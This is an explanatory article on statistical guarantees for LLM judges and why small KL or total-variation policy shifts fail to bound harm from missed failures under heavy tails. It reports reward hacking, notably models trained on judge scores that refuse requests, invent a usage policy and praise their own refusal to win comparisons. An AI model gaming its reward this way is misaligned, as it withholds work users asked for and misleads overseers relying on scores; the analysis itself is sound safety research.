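# Why a small divergence between policies does not limit how bad an AI judge's missed failures can be

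## What does a certificate for an AI judge promise?

An AI judge is a model, usually a large language model, that scores or compares another model's outputs in place of a human. It may pick the better of two answers to a question, grade a single answer, or label it acceptable or unacceptable. Developers use judges because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give the example of a million pairs of model outputs, which human annotators could hardly handle. In evaluation, the judge's verdicts are used to rank models on benchmarks and leaderboards. In training, its scores are the reward that a model learns to increase through reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks such as writing or advice, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

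AI judges often disagree with humans, and their confidence is a poor guide to when they do. Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo to choose between two answers, and it matched the human choice in 72% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat assistants, and in 76% on a set of summaries. The probability it assigned to its own verdicts differed from its actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, and it tended to be overconfident. This is why researchers are interested in certificates. A certificate is a statistical guarantee about a judge, together with the conditions under which it holds. The best-developed certificates limit how often a judge disagrees with humans. How researchers compute them determines whether they also limit the damage from failures the judge misses after the judged model changes slightly.

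### Selective evaluation

A judge need not rule on everything. In selective evaluation it rules only when its confidence reaches a threshold λ, and otherwise it abstains or passes the case on, to a stronger judge or to a human. The judged share (many papers call it coverage) is the fraction of cases on which the judge rules. Human agreement is the share of those judged cases in which its verdict matches the human one. The user chooses a tolerated disagreement rate α and a failure probability δ, and the guarantee of Jung and colleagues then reads:

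P(verdict matches human | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The inner probability in the formula is over future cases, while the outer one, 1 − δ, is over calibration sets, the human-labelled samples on which researchers compute the threshold. With α = δ = 0.1, at most one calibration set in ten gives a threshold at which true agreement is below 90%.

For a given candidate threshold, the method counts the n calibration cases on which the judge would rule, and the k among them on which it disagrees with the human label. The ratio k/n estimates the disagreement rate, but a lucky sample can make it too low. The method therefore uses an upper bound, which is the largest true rate at which k or fewer disagreements in n cases would still have a probability of at least δ. Each judged case is in effect a toss of the same biased coin, so the binomial distribution gives this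 bound exactly. For a target of 10% and δ = 0.1, a judge with no disagreements needs at least 22 cases to pass (the bound is 9.9% at 22 cases and 10.4% at 21). A judge that has ruled on 200 cases passes with at most 14 disagreements.

That settles only one threshold. Testing many and keeping the most generous one that passes would make it more likely that a bad threshold passes by luck. Jung and colleagues avoid this with fixed-sequence testing. They fix the order in advance, start at a very strict threshold such as 0.999, lower it step by step, and keep the last threshold before the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, which has probability at most δ, so it needs no extra correction for the number of thresholds.

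The quality of the confidence measure mainly affects the share of cases the judge decides. The paper's measure, Simulated Annotators, prompts the judge several times, each time with a few examples of one human annotator's choices, and averages the resulting probabilities. When the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low. The paper also chains judges, so that a cheap model goes first and a stronger one judges only the cases the cheap one left undecided. It divides δ among the judges so that the overall promise still holds.

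The main test used TL;DR, a dataset of posts with pairs of summaries and several human preferences for each pair. The chain ran from Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo. The experiment used 500 calibration items, a 90% target and δ = 0.1, and was repeated over 1,000 random splits of the data. The judged share averaged 55.7%, and 90.8% of runs met the target, about what δ = 0.1 implies. When GPT-4-turbo ruled on every case, no run met the target. Accepting its rulings whenever its uncalibrated confidence was above 0.9 gave a judged share of 89.6%, and 42% of runs met the target. Using the raw ratio k/n in place of the upper bound, again with GPT-4-turbo alone, gave a judged share of 57.7% and a success rate of 47.5%. The upper bound's margin for sampling luck therefore accounts for most of the improvement in the success rate, and it lowers the judged share only slightly.

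### Certificates since then

Work published in 2026 has widened the range of such guarantees and raised the share of cases judged. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averages the two preferences, which counters the bias towards whichever answer comes first. To calibrate for a 10% error target, the method adds 0.1 for every correct verdict the judge would issue, subtracts 0.9 for every wrong one, and picks the loosest threshold that leaves a total of at least 1. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge could then rule on 54.3% of cases, against 17.1% with the *Trust or Escalate* procedure, although the researchers ran that procedure with a confidence score that could take only three values.

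The gain comes with a weaker guarantee. Badshah and colleagues claim that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below α on average over calibration sets, not for any particular set. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and harmful answers, the error of a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 9.5% with a standard deviation of 3.9 points over 1,000 splits, so individual splits must often have exceeded 10%. The proof also seems to need a further condition. For example, a judge could have the same confidence in every case and err on half of them. It would be rejected on nearly all calibration sets, but when it passed by luck, half of its accepted verdicts would be wrong. The experiments, in which error was at or just under the target, support the method better than the theorem does.

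*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), covers judges that must pick one answer out of five, ten or twenty. They first use the calibration set to find how long a shortlist must be to contain the human favourite with probability 1 − α. The judge then picks the top answer on the shortlist if that answer's lead over the runner-up passes a threshold. They set this threshold with the same binomial bound and fixed sequence as before, at a tolerated error of ε. Agreement with the human favourite is then at least (1 − ε)(1 − α), or 81% when ε and α are both 10%. With ten candidate summaries and a 120-billion-parameter judge, the two-step method ruled on 70% of cases and met the target in 96.8% of runs. A single step with the same score ruled on 56% of cases and met the target in 76.4% of runs.

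Li and colleagues attribute the single-step failures to a loss of monotonicity: with many candidates, higher confidence no longer reliably means higher agreement. That may be part of the explanation, but the argument above for fixed-sequence testing does not use monotonicity, and a badly ordered score should reduce the judged share before it breaks the promise. Their own combined guarantee does need a monotonicity condition, that the shortlist misses the human favourite less often as the judge's lead grows. They support this condition with measurements but do not prove it.

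*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the method to factual answers rather than preferences. The judge can search the web when its confidence is low, and the paper calibrates one threshold for verdicts reached without a search and another for verdicts reached after one.

### Every disagreement counts as one

All these methods score a verdict 1 if it differs from the human label and 0 if it matches. The binomial bound depends on this scoring because it bounds the number of disagreements.

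Suppose a parent asks a model how much of a fever medicine to give a child. One answer is correct but muddled, and another gives ten times the right dose. A human reviewer would reject both. If the judge accepts both, each is an escaping output (one that the judge accepts and a human would reject) and adds one to k. Distinguishing them requires a measure of harm, a non-negative number for how bad an output is. Severity is the size of that number. For example, harm could be 0 for a clear and correct answer, 1 for the muddled one and 10,000 for the overdose. These figures are arbitrary, but any scale on which the overdose is far worse leads to the same conclusion.

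Suppose two judges each disagree with humans on 5% of judged cases, but one's errors are all muddled answers let through and the other's are all overdoses let through. Their certificates are identical, although average harm per judged case is 0.05 for the first and 500 for the second. The same calculation would not work with harm in place of the 0 or 1, because the result would no longer be a binomial count, and a few hundred calibration cases may contain no severe failure.

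α limits how often disagreements occur among all the cases the judge rules on, including those it rejects, so the failure rate among accepted outputs can be much higher than α. If a judge rules on 1,000 outputs and accepts 200, a disagreement rate of 10% allows 100 disagreements. All 100 could be failures that the judge accepted, which would make up half of the accepted outputs.

### The later cases must resemble the calibration cases

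The coin-toss argument works only if the later cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Statisticians often use a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and later cases together would not change the probability of what one sees. Jung and colleagues, Badshah and colleagues in *SCOPE*, and Li and colleagues all state such a condition.

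The outputs a judge sees depend on the model's policy, which is the probability distribution over outputs that the model gives for a prompt. The base policy is the reference policy, here the one on which the judge was calibrated. In the medicine example, the base policy might give the clear answer with probability 70%, the muddled one with 29% and the overdose with 1%. After further training, these probabilities might be 70%, 28% and 2%. The parent's question is the same, but the judge now receives outputs from a different distribution.

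*Trust or Escalate* tests this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Jung and colleagues split the data so that no model whose answers were used for calibration appeared in the test. At an 85% target, 91.0% of runs still succeeded, and the share of cases judged fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. This is reassuring for a judge that evaluates one more ordinary chatbot. But the test replaced one group of existing models with another, and none of these models had learned from the judge's scores.

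Other changes moved error rates further from their target. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated *SCOPE* to a 10% error rate on the fairly easy RewardBench and applied the threshold to MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena, the error rate was 15% to 20%. Calibrating on either of those and applying the threshold to RewardBench gave error rates of 3.5% to 6.7%, below the target. The same judge can also be much worse on one model's answers than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this with Youden's index, which is the share of right answers the judge passes plus the share of wrong answers it fails, minus one. A perfect judge has an index of 1, and one that guesses at random has an index of 0. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had an index of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. The gap on mathematics was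 smaller and could have been chance, so the effect is uneven across subjects. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls the general problem transport failure. Even when the prompts are identical, a new policy writes in a different style, and a given judge score no longer corresponds to the same quality.

Training a model on the judge's scores makes the shift systematic. The score becomes a proxy reward, which training raises in place of the true utility that the developers want, and the error is the difference between the two. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether they score high because they are good or because the judge overrates them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models on the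 small judges' scores. When the judges scored without reasoning first, the training reward kept rising while the scores given by gpt-oss-120b began to fall.

Models trained with judges that did reason scored very well with gpt-oss-120b too. They learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly broke, and add a self-assessment that praised the refusal. This strategy also worked with GPT-4.1 as judge, and an 8-billion-parameter model using it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. The reference judge was itself a model, so the experiment did not directly measure agreement with humans, but few people would prefer a refusal based on an invented policy to the story they asked for.

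Selection has a similar effect without any training. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs have a feature that gets them the judge's top score, although a human would reject them. A certificate with a 10% target can easily be true of this judge. But if the developer draws 16 outputs for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one of the 16 has the feature is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, and in those cases the developer keeps an output that a human would reject.

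One remedy is to keep calibrating. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a paper on certified abstention, cites recent findings that these guarantees fail when the data shifts unless someone verifies them again. For judges that reward agents operating computer interfaces, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a system that trains its reward model on the current policy's behaviour, but still lists robustness under sustained optimisation as an open problem. New labels for every policy change are expensive, but even a small change can matter.

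### Measuring the change, and the tails

That argument depends on how far a policy has moved, which the density ratio measures for each output. The ratio is the output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. In the medicine example, it is 1 for the clear answer, about 0.97 for the muddled one and 2 for the overdose.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outputs. Here the difference is largest for the set that contains only the overdose, which has a probability of 2% under one policy and 1% under the other, so the distance is 0.01. The distance ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no outputs in common.

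KL divergence is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the density ratio, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. In the example, it is 0.70 × ln 1 + 0.28 × ln(0.28/0.29) + 0.02 × ln 2, or about 0.004 nats. If the new policy can produce something the base policy never does, the KL divergence is infinite, even if total variation is tiny. KL is the measure practitioners see most often, because common training methods can subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the model near a reference policy. Liu and colleagues left this penalty out of their runs after finding that it did not improve performance.

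By either measure the two policies are close, but the overdose has become twice as likely. How much that matters depends on how bad the rare outputs can be, and so on the tail of the distribution of harm. A quantity is light-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls at least as fast as some exponential as t grows, and heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential. Human height is light-tailed, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average. Wealth is usually considered heavy-tailed, and many people are a thousand times as rich as the average.

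Suppose the probability of harm above t is e^(−t) in a light-tailed system and 1/t² (for t of at least 1) in a heavy-tailed one. At t = 10, these probabilities are about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 100. At t = 20, they are about 1 in 500 million and 1 in 400. Doubling the severity from 10 to 20 therefore makes the event about 22,000 times rarer in the light-tailed system but only four times rarer in the heavy-tailed one. A heavy tail does not by itself make expected harm infinite, since average harm here is finite in both systems, at 1 and 2. Any harm with a fixed maximum is light-tailed, however large the maximum, because the probability of exceeding it is zero.

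## What does a total-variation limit say about the outputs that escape?

A limit on total variation extends a certificate from one policy to another almost by definition. If the distance is d, the probability of any set of outputs, including those that escape, can rise by at most d. If escaping outputs make up 2% of what the base policy produces and d is 0.01, they make up at most 3% of what the new policy produces. This holds even if training pushed the new policy towards outputs that the judge overrates, because the limit covers the worst policy within distance d.

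The argument assumes that only the policy has changed, and that the prompts, the judge and the human labeling standard have stayed the same. If the policy has changed more on some prompts than on others, d is the average distance over prompts. If the judge compares two answers drawn from the same policy, the distance for the pair can reach 2d − d², or 0.0199 when d is 0.01.

### When the judge abstains

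In selective evaluation the certificate limits disagreement among the cases the judge rules on, so the bound needs an adjustment. Suppose the judge rules on a share c of the base policy's outputs and disagrees with humans on a share α of those. As fractions of all outputs, it then judges cα wrongly and c(1 − α) rightly. The worst new policy takes probability d from the rightly judged outputs and gives it to the wrongly judged ones. The judged share stays at c, and the disagreement rate among judged cases becomes

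(cα + d) / c = α + d/c.

With α = 0.10, c = 0.8 and d = 0.01, the worst case is 11.25%. Shifting the same probability from abstentions to wrong verdicts gives a lower figure, 0.09/0.81 or 11.1%, and shifting it from right verdicts to abstentions gives 0.08/0.79, or 10.1%.

Because the formula divides by c, the disagreement rate can rise more for a cautious judge, which rules on fewer cases. If a judge rules on only 10% of cases, its disagreement rate could go from 10% to 20% with the same d. The same formula applies to accepted outputs, with the accepted share in place of c. If the judge accepts one output in five, the failure rate among accepted outputs can rise by 5 percentage points.

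A developer who knows d can allow for it in advance. In the example, calibrating to 8.75% keeps disagreement below 10%. By the binomial bound, a judge with no disagreements then needs 26 calibration cases instead of 22, a small increase.

The increase in the worst case stays small only while d does. Drawing two outputs for each prompt and keeping the one with the higher score already gives a d of 0.25, because the top half of outputs by score then makes up 75% of the total instead of 50%. The worst case for the example judge is then 41%. Keeping the best of 16 gives a d of about 0.78, and the bound no longer rules out disagreement on every judged case.

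### The coverage gap

Researchers in conformal prediction have derived the same kind of bound. Conformal prediction uses a calibration set to build, for each new case, a set of candidate answers that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. Researchers in this field call that probability coverage, which here does not mean the judged share. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) define the coverage gap as the coverage lost when calibration cases and later cases are not exchangeable. If every calibration case comes from the base policy and the new case comes from a policy at distance d, their general bound on the gap is just under 2d.

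The factor of two comes from a proof that swaps the new case with each calibration case in turn. The proof allows each calibration case to have its own distribution, which is useful if the policy keeps changing while humans are labelling, because recent cases can then get more weight. The factor is unnecessary with a single base policy. For that setting, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows in a few lines that the gap is at most d.

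The bound adds d to the target α, and Barber and colleagues point out that this can be a substantial increase when α is very low. For example, with α = 0.1% and d = 1%, the guarantee weakens to 1.1%, eleven times the target.

Comparing only the scores that the method uses, rather than the raw data, can also tighten the bound. For text the difference can be very large. A model that rephrases all its answers may be at a total-variation distance close to 1 from its old policy, even though the judge's confidence and its agreement with humans have hardly changed. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) goes further and compares only the probabilities that a score falls below some threshold. The largest difference between those probabilities, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is often much smaller than total variation. In one of the paper's examples, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance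 supports a 90% guarantee that total variation cannot support at any setting of α.

### Estimating the distance

All these bounds need a value for d. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, describe d as typically unknown, and Correia and Louizos say that estimating it is impractical without the two probability densities. With text, two samples of a thousand long answers each will probably have no answer in common even if they come from the same policy, so a naive comparison would give a distance of 1.

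Several papers therefore switch to the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability must travel along the score scale to turn one distribution into the other. Samples of scores are enough to estimate it. *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to switch. Total variation does not depend on where two score distributions differ, but the coverage gap depends on their difference at one particular threshold.

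Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, also use a Wasserstein bound, but assume the maximum size of the shift is known in advance. That may be reasonable for camera noise, which has physical limits, but it is harder to justify for a model in training. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ordinary calibration with a target of 80% coverage gave 76% under mild distortion and 30% under strong distortion.

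Developers who own both models are better placed to calculate the total variation distance than these papers suggest, because a language model assigns a probability to every output it generates. The distance equals the average, over outputs of the base policy, of how far the density ratio falls short of 1 (counting ratios above 1 as no shortfall). In the medicine example, only the muddled answer became rarer, from 29% to 28%, so the average is 0.29 × (1 − 0.28/0.29), or 0.01. The calculation needs no human labels, but it does need both models' probabilities, which someone judging another company's chatbot usually lacks.

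Density ratios can also correct a calibration set directly by giving more weight to cases that resemble the new policy's outputs. *Range-GRPO* (2026), a method for training on judge scores, uses a version of this reweighting to correct for policy updates.

*CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) studies judges whose mix of incoming cases shifts. It sorts the cases into groups, estimates how much each group's share has changed, and reweights the calibration cases to match. Its guarantee still includes two total-variation terms, one for changes in the inputs within a group and one for changes in how often the judge is right on the same input. Without further assumptions, unlabelled data cannot put an upper limit on either term. New human labels can reveal a problem, but finding none does not prove that the terms are small.

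Shihab and Afrin tested 336 transfers between tasks, using eight judges and seven subject areas. The prediction sets concern whether the judge is right, so they can contain "right", "wrong" or both. Ordinary calibration with a 90% target covered the truth in 88.2% of cases on average and fell short of the target in 128 transfers. The new method averaged 96.2% and fell short in 48, mainly because it included both labels in most sets. Its sets contained 1.87 labels on average, so it usually left open whether the judge was right. They also prove that if the judge's accuracy on given inputs may change in any way, a method that guarantees 90% coverage must include at least 1.8 labels on average.

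### From the rate of failures to their harm

Suppose harm lies between 0 and B, and outputs the judge rejects cause no harm. Average harm is then the integral, over severity levels t from 0 to B, of the probability that harm exceeds t. Under a total-variation limit of d, each of those probabilities can rise by at most d, so average harm can rise by at most dB. Farinhas and colleagues prove the general version, in which the average of any quantity between A and B changes by at most (B − A)d.

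Bounds of this type explicitly include the cap on harm, B. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which extends conformal methods from coverage to average loss, accounts for shifted data by adding B times the sum of the total-variation distances between each calibration case and the new one. With 500 calibration cases at a distance of 0.01 each, the added term is five times the maximum harm, so the bound rules nothing out. Farinhas and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average, which keeps the added term below 2dB, where d is the distance for each case.

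Suppose the judge accepts all three answers in the medicine example, with their harms of 0, 1 and 10,000. The two that a human would reject together make up 30% of outputs under both policies, so the disagreement rate is unchanged. But average harm rises from 100.29 to 200.28, an increase of 99.99, when the most the bound allows is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. If the judge is equally confident about the muddled answer and the overdose, the tighter bounds that compare only scores show no shift, because both answers are disagreements with the same score. These bounds improve the guarantee on the rate by ignoring differences between outputs that have the same score, and severity may be one of those differences.

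How much dB restricts harm therefore depends on B. With d = 0.01, average harm can rise by 0.01 if B is 1 and by 10,000 if B is a million. Keeping the rise below 1 when B is a million would require a distance below one in a million, and confirming such a small distance from samples would take millions of outputs.

If harm has no cap, a limit on total variation distance does not bound average harm. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves this with a policy that follows the base policy with probability 1 − ε and, with probability ε, produces one particular output of harm h. Its total variation distance from the base policy is at most ε whatever h is, but its average harm is at least εh, which grows without limit as h does. Training need not lead to a policy like this, but a limit on total variation does not rule it out.

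### Limits stated in KL divergence

Pinsker's inequality turns a limit on KL divergence into one on total variation:

d ≤ √(KL / 2).

A KL divergence of 0.0002 nats therefore keeps d at or below 0.01. The limit can be loose. In the medicine example, KL is about 0.004 nats, so the inequality gives a limit of 0.045, but d is actually 0.01. Above 2 nats, the limit exceeds 1 and is useless. Farinhas and colleagues also mention the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, d ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), which gives a limit that always stays below 1 but is already 0.93 at 2 nats.

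Combining Pinsker's inequality with the bound for capped harm shows that expected harm can rise by at most B√(KL/2), where B is the cap. Halving this maximum therefore requires cutting KL to a quarter. For a cap of a million and a KL of 0.0002 nats, the maximum rise is again 10,000, but this method gives no limit if harm is uncapped. Converting KL to total variation also discards KL's infinite penalty on outputs that the base policy never produces.

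### Binary forecasts and open-ended payoffs

A limit on how often something happens does not limit how much harm it does. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise while holding a position that profits if it falls. He is not contradicting himself, because he thinks a fall is unlikely but could be very large. His forecast depends only on the probability of a fall, while the value of his position also depends on the size of the fall. A certified disagreement rate is like the binary forecast in that it covers only how often disagreements occur, while harm, like the trader's payoff, also depends on how bad they are.

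Taleb measures the error from confusing the two. Multiplying a threshold K by the probability that harm exceeds K gives the expected harm from events above K only if every such event does exactly K of harm. For light tails, the ratio of the true expected harm to this estimate approaches 1 as K grows. For a tail that falls like 1/tᵃ, with a above 1, the ratio is a/(a − 1). In the two systems compared earlier, with tails of e^(−t) and 1/t², events above 20 do average harm of 21 and 40. For the distribution behind the saying that 20% of people own 80% of the land, a is about 1.16, so the ratio is more than seven.

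The failure rate and the expected harm from failures can move in opposite directions. One of the paper's examples is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, with the average held fixed while the spread increases. If the standard deviation of the logarithm rises from 1 to 4, the probability of an above-average outcome falls from 31% to about 2%, but those outcomes' share of the average rises from 69% to 98%. If the quantity were harm and every above-average outcome counted as a failure, failures would become much rarer but do more harm in total.

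The share of forecasts that are right can be estimated from a fairly small sample, however heavy the tail of the quantity being forecast, while estimating an average payoff with a heavy tail takes a far larger one. Disagreement is also a yes-or-no count, so a few hundred labels are enough for a useful bound on its rate, α, which is part of the appeal of certifying it.

Halving the rate of escaping outputs halves their expected harm if the mix of severities stays the same, so Taleb's claim that calibrated probabilities are meaningless for most businesses seems too strong if applied to judges. But a total-variation limit allows the mix of severities to change.

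For many uses of AI judges, though, the disagreement rate is enough. Taleb accepts that some payoffs are binary, such as a casino bet or the result of a referendum. A chatbot leaderboard is similar. Each comparison counts once, so a wrong verdict affects at most one comparison and B is 1. Average harm per judged case is then no greater than the disagreement rate, which is 11.25% in the worked example. Much the same is true of choosing between two summaries of a forum post. Asking annotators to grade severity in such tasks would add expense with little benefit.

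This reply depends on the cap holding for every prompt the certificate covers. A general assistant gets both requests for poems and questions about doses, and a single figure for d averages over both. If 1% of prompts concern doses, a policy could change completely on those, stay the same on all the others, and still be at a distance of only 0.01. If harm on the dosing questions can reach 10,000, average harm over all prompts could rise by 100. Li and colleagues warn that their own agreement guarantees are not certificates of correctness and that human oversight remains important when the stakes are high.

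## Why can a small KL divergence hide a very large expected error?

Pinsker's inequality gives the same limit on the increase in probability for every set of outputs, common or rare. Using the KL divergence directly gives a much tighter limit on the probability of a single rare event, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, and a rare output needs a very large ratio to become common. Whether KL divergence also limits expected error or expected harm depends on the tail of the error or harm distribution.

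### One rare event

Suppose the base policy gives an overdose in one answer out of a million, and the new policy's KL divergence from it is 0.01 nats. That is a small change compared with drawing two outputs for each prompt and keeping the higher-scoring one, which gives a KL divergence of up to ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.19 nats, by a formula proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024).

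To find how common overdoses can become, sort all outputs into two groups, overdoses and everything else. Sorting outputs into groups never increases the KL divergence between two policies. This is a simple case of the data-processing inequality, one of the basic properties of KL in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024). If overdoses have probability p under the base policy and q under the new one, then

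q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ 0.01.

With p at one in a million, the largest q that satisfies this is about 0.0016. Pinsker's inequality allows 0.07, which is 45 times as much. But 0.0016 is still almost 1,600 times the base probability, and a policy can reach it by scaling up the probability of every overdose answer by that factor and making every other answer very slightly less likely.

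The probability of a rarer event can rise by an even larger factor. An event with a base probability of one in a billion can rise to about 0.0008, and one with a base probability of one in a trillion to about 0.0005. Lowering the base probability p from one in a million to one in a trillion cuts the maximum only to about a third, because p enters the formula through its logarithm. For any rare event, the new policy can reach a probability of at least KL / ln(1/p). For base distributions whose tail falls like a power of x, *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) likewise shows that, within a fixed divergence of this type, the highest possible probability of exceeding x falls only like 1/ln x.

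An event that does harm h and has probability p under the reference policy can add roughly h × KL / ln(1/p) or more to expected harm. A small KL keeps this increase small only if h grows no faster than ln(1/p) as events become rarer. When the probability of harm above t is e^(−t), ln(1/p) equals t, so the two grow at the same rate. When harm is heavy-tailed, t grows faster than ln(1/p), so even a small KL can allow a very large increase in expected harm.

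### Theorem 1: heavy tails remove the limit

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this as a theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using a KL penalty and a reward model that imitates human preferences. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call Goodhart's law catastrophic when the proxy reward rises without limit but true utility is no better than before. The result about true utility needs further assumptions, but the rise in proxy reward follows from a general fact about probability distributions.

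Let X be either a judge's error on an output or the output's harm, and let Q be the distribution of X under the base policy. By Theorem 1, if Q is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M, however large, and any ε > 0, however small, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε.

The proof constructs P from Q after shifting X so that its mean under Q is zero. For a number c and a threshold t larger than c, it raises the probability that X exceeds t from p(t), the probability under Q, to c/t. It does this by multiplying all probabilities above t by the same factor, and scaling down those at or below t by another common factor so that the total is still 1.

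The mean rises by the amount of probability moved times the average distance it moves:

rise = (c/t − p(t)) × (mean of X above t − mean of X at or below t).

The mean of the values above t is more than t, and the mean of the values at or below t is negative because the overall mean is zero. The two means are therefore more than t apart, so the overall mean rises by more than c − t·p(t). Since Q has a finite mean, t·p(t) goes to zero as t grows, so in the limit the overall mean rises by at least c.

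The KL divergence is easy to compute because the density ratio takes only two values, one on each side of t:

KL = (1 − c/t) ln[(1 − c/t) / (1 − p(t))] + (c/t) ln[(c/t) / p(t)].

As t grows, 1 − c/t and 1 − p(t) both approach 1, so the term for outputs at or below t goes to zero. The term for outputs above t is at most (c/t) ln(1/p(t)), since c/t is less than 1. Because the tail is heavy, for every positive number a, p(t) > e^(−at) once t is large enough. Then ln(1/p(t)) < at, so the term is less than ac. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the KL divergence goes to zero. Choosing c above M and then a large enough t completes the proof.

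With a lighter tail, the last step can fail. For an exponential tail, (c/t) ln(1/p(t)) equals c at every t, so moving the threshold further out does not reduce it. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, it is about ct/2, which grows with t. For a tail of e^(−√t), it is c/√t, which does go to zero. That distribution has a finite mean, variance and higher moments, so a finite variance does not rule out a very large expected error at a small KL divergence.

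### How large the effect is

Kwa and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a distribution whose tail falls like 1/t³. They increase the probability of exceeding t to t^(−0.8), which falls more slowly than c/t, so the mean keeps growing as the threshold t increases. The table makes the same change to a Pareto distribution, in which X is at least 1 and exceeds t with probability exactly 1/t³. Its mean before the change is 1.5.

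| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding t | New probability of exceeding t | Rise in the mean | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.025 | 3.7 | 0.23 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 0.00063 | 9.5 | 0.012 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000016 | 24 | 0.00047 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.00000001 | 150 | 0.0000005 |

If X is harm, the policy with a threshold of 10⁶ makes average harm about 17 times as large, even though its total variation distance from the base policy is only 0.000016. For a judge that rules on 80% of cases with 10% disagreement, this change in policy could raise disagreement to at most 10.002%, so a certificate of agreement would barely change. An auditor who read 10,000 of the new policy's outputs would have only about a 15% chance of seeing an extreme one.

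The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. A model that learns from its own samples will not sample an output with a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸ unless earlier training has made it likelier. Kwa and colleagues accept that these policies are only one family of high-reward policies, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. But ordinary training runs can sample outputs with a base probability of one in a million, and at that threshold a divergence of 0.23 nats is enough to more than triple the mean.

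Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) found the same problem nine years earlier in *What's in a ball?*, a paper on financial and insurance risk. They asked how large the expected loss could be if the true distribution lay within a given KL divergence of the assumed one. For heavy-tailed losses, the expected loss can be infinite even when the divergence is arbitrarily small.

In the Pareto example, a second distribution with a tail of 1/t has an infinite mean, but its KL divergence from the original is only 2 − ln 3, or about 0.90 nats. A policy that follows the second distribution once in a thousand outputs, and the original otherwise, also has an infinite mean, even though its KL divergence from the original is at most about 0.0009 nats.

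Kruse and colleagues call this worst case overly pessimistic unless the true mean could be infinite. The objection is fair in insurance, where a model's weak points have no effect on which storms occur. It is weaker for a policy trained on a judge's scores, because training favours outputs that the judge overrates.

### Light tails: the Donsker–Varadhan formula

For light-tailed quantities, a small KL divergence does limit the mean. The standard proof starts from the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For distributions P and Q and any function g for which the averages are finite,

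KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[g] − ln E_Q[e^g],

where E_P and E_Q are averages under P and Q. To see why, multiply each probability in Q by e^g and rescale the result so that it sums to 1. The left side of the inequality minus the right side is exactly the KL divergence of P from this new distribution, and KL divergences are never negative.

Now let g be s(X − μ), where μ is the mean of X under Q and s is any positive number. Rearranging gives

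E_P[X] − μ ≤ (KL + ln E_Q[e^(s(X−μ))]) / s.

*Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) proves a general version of this bound, already optimized over s. If X follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the logarithm on the right is s²σ²/2, the best s is √(2 KL)/σ, and the mean can rise by at most σ√(2 KL), which is 0.14 standard deviations at 0.01 nats. Shifting the bell curve to the right by that amount reaches the bound exactly. *Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Gibbs-ERM Principle* (2019) gives the same bound for every sub-Gaussian quantity, meaning one whose exponential averages are no larger than those of a bell curve.

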